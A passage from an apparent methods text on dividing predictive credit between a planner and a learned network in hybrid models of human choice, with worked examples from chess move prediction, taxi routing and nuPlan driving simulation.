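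For river flow, adding the full process model to the network makes predictions slightly worse, yet the Shapley average assigns the process model 0.37 of the 0.84 total. Even NonSense, a process model that sends water through the soil last, is assigned 0.22 of 0.80. A planner with a seriously wrong structure could likewise be assigned a sizable share.

The weight δ in Wang and colleagues' models can't replace these scores, because the network can rescale its outputs. Replacing components one at a time divides the gain more finely, but the result again depends on the order. In the reward-learning studies, a free-form update rule improved a model that lacked forgetting and repetition, but not one that already had both.

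### Controls for size, chance and individual differences

A hybrid may predict better than the network alone because it has more parameters. The modeler should therefore train a control network as large as the hybrid's, on the same data and for as long, but without the planner's output. If this control had a loss of 1.36 nats in the invented example, the planner would have accounted for only 0.06 of the 0.10 nats attributed to it when it is added last.

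Carlson's paired versions of Matilda, with and without engine scores, are a good example of this control. The gain doesn't depend on using one particular engine, since it also appeared when Carlson repeated the experiment with Lc0, which searches differently from Stockfish. For players rated 2900 to 3000, Lc0's scores reduced the loss as much as Stockfish's had. Above 3000, they reduced it by 6.6%, about two thirds as much as Stockfish's, perhaps because Carlson limited Lc0 to a short search.

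Another control is the shuffled planner described earlier, which leaves the network with the same number of inputs and the same range of values. Shuffling only the test data is less reliable because it creates combinations that were absent from training, such as an open road paired with the scores for a dead end. The network's errors on those combinations are a poor measure of what the planner contributes. Verdinelli and Wasserman warn that measures which remove the correlation between inputs can be biased where data are sparse.

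The modeler also needs to know how much the gain would vary with other participants. Choices by one person resemble each other, so treating them as independent makes the estimate look too precise. Suppose 50 people make 200 choices each, and the planner improves the log-likelihood by an average of 0.10 nats per choice. People's average improvements have a standard deviation of 0.30, and the improvement on each choice varies around that person's average with a standard deviation of 1 nat. Resampling the 10,000 choices individually gives a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.12. Resampling people, with each person's choices kept together, gives about 0.01 to 0.19.

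For the 105 players rated above 3000, the fully trained Matilda reduced the loss by 21.9% in blitz and rapid games combined. Carlson resampled players 2,000 times and got an interval of 17.8% to 26.1%. Ten players supplied 39% of those moves, but predictions improved for 91% of the players. For players rated between 2900 and 3000, the reduction was 11.9% when every move counted equally but about 7% for a typical player, because the gains were larger for people who played a lot.

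Plonsky and colleagues resampled the 60 test problems instead of the people, so their intervals indicate how the ranking might change with other gambles. Fourteen of the other entries were not significantly worse than the winner. A modeler who wants to generalize to both new people and new tasks should resample both.

Resampling test data does not account for randomness in training. If each model's loss has a standard deviation of 0.02 nats across random seeds, the difference between two models has a standard deviation of about 0.028. A gain of 0.03 from the planner, measured with one run of each model, could therefore easily be luck. Averaging five runs of each model reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.013.

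### Breaking the gain down by situation

An average gain of 0.10 nats could come from a planner that helps a little everywhere, one that gains 0.50 in a fifth of situations and nothing in the rest, or one that gains 0.30 in half of them and loses 0.10 in the other half. A modeler can distinguish these cases by calculating the four scores separately for different groups of choices.

Two obvious ways to divide the data are by skill, since search helped much more with strong chess players than with weak ones, and by distance to the goal. When a traveler is one turn from her destination, the planner and the network will probably both predict her choice. Farther away, several routes may be nearly equal in reward, so habit can influence the choice more. Chess has no simple measure of distance, but Carlson divided games by move number. Matilda reduced the loss by only 0.24% in the first ten moves,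 counting both players' moves, and by 3% to 4% from the middle of the game onward. Players often know their openings by heart, so search can improve the predictions less there.

If planning generalizes better than imitation, a planner should also help more in unfamiliar situations. In the Shanghai taxi study, the imitation policy did especially badly on new destinations when it had few trips to learn from. To check this in other data, a modeler can group choices by how often similar ones occur in the training data. Carlson did a limited version of this by removing test moves that the same player had already made in the same position in the training data. These were 23% of the moves by players rated above 3000, but removing them lowered the reduction in loss only from 21.9% to 20.9%, so the gain does not come from memorizing players' favorite lines.

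Matilda's gain was 4.1% when players had less than ten seconds left and 2.6% when they had more than a minute. Players usually run short of time late in the game, when Matilda's gains are larger anyway, so the stage of the game may explain some of the difference. If time pressure itself increases the gain, that would seem to conflict with Jacob and colleagues' finding that search helps more in slower games, and with the idea that search represents deliberate calculation. To separate the effects of time and stage, a modeler would have to compare positions from the same stage of the game with different amounts of time left.

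When predictive gains are compared across groups of moves, the groups should depend only on what the modeler knew before the person chose. Matilda reduced the loss by 34.5% on moves that matched Stockfish's first choice and increased it by 3.8% on the others. That pattern would appear even if the engine's scores were useless for prediction. Suppose people play the engine's move half the time in every position, and a model raises its predicted probability of that move from 0.5 to 0.6. The model gains 0.18 nats whenever they play the move and loses 0.22 whenever they don't, so its predictions look better in the first group but get worse on average.

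### Likelihood, accuracy and whole trajectories

The planner's share of the predictive gain also depends on whether the gain is measured by accuracy or likelihood. In Jacob and colleagues' results, adding search last raised accuracy slightly but did not improve likelihood. For chess players rated 1900, search with an exploration constant of 1 raised accuracy from 53.2% to 53.8%, while the loss went from 1.440 to 1.443 nats, a change within the margin of error. In Go, the same setting raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.1%, while the loss went from 1.388 to 1.391.

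Accuracy and loss diverge because accuracy depends only on the most probable move. If search raises the right move's probability from 0.39 to 0.41 and makes it the most probable, the prediction becomes correct, but the loss falls by only 0.05 nats. If search also cuts the probability of a blunder from 0.02 to 0.002, the loss rises by 2.3 nats when someone makes that blunder, and accuracy doesn't change. The learned part can reduce the loss without changing accuracy. Carlson gave Matilda a learned description of each player's style, which reduced the loss for players rated above 2500 from 1.070 to 1.066 nats but left accuracy at 62.8%. Style mostly affects which of several reasonable moves a player prefers.

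The ranking of the two parts can reverse when models are compared on whole simulated trajectories, because small errors can accumulate during a simulation. The log-likelihood of a recorded trip is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its choices, so using it divides the gain between the parts in the same way as scoring single choices.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) measured both kinds of performance on nuPlan, a driving simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded traffic. Its planner proposes 15 paths that differ in speed and position in the lane, simulates each for four seconds, and picks the best by progress, comfort and traffic rules. A small network predicts the human driver's path over the next eight seconds. In the hybrid, a similar network corrects the planner's path. The baseline in the table is a network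 given only the car's current motion. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Baseline | Planner alone | Network alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the human's recorded path | 69 | 42 | 86 | 84 |
| Quality of driving in simulation | 51 | 92 | 54 | 92 |

Adding the planner to the network lowers the score for matching the human's path by 2 points but raises the simulated driving score by 38. Adding the network to the planner raises the matching score by 42 points but doesn't change the driving score. This is because the simulator uses only the first two seconds of a planned path to steer, and Dauner and colleagues let the network correct only what comes later.

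The network alone also depended on the planner, because its inputs included the center line of the route the planner had selected by searching the road map. Without the center line, the network's match to the human's path fell from 86 to 72. Some of the network's predictive accuracy therefore comes from route planning, just as some of a chess search's accuracy comes from imitation when it uses values trained on human data.

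A high simulated driving score also doesn't show that a planner drives like a person. When the surrounding cars could react, replaying the human driver's own path scored only 80, while the planner scored 92. *Mosaic* (2026) reports that adding rules to newer learned planners still raises their nuPlan driving scores substantially, which is evidence that the rules improve driving but not that people follow them. To divide the credit for predicting people over whole trajectories, a modeler should run all four models in simulation and compare their results with what people achieved, such as arrival times, near misses or final scores. In Hanabi, planning received much more credit under this comparison than when models were judged by their accuracy on single moves.
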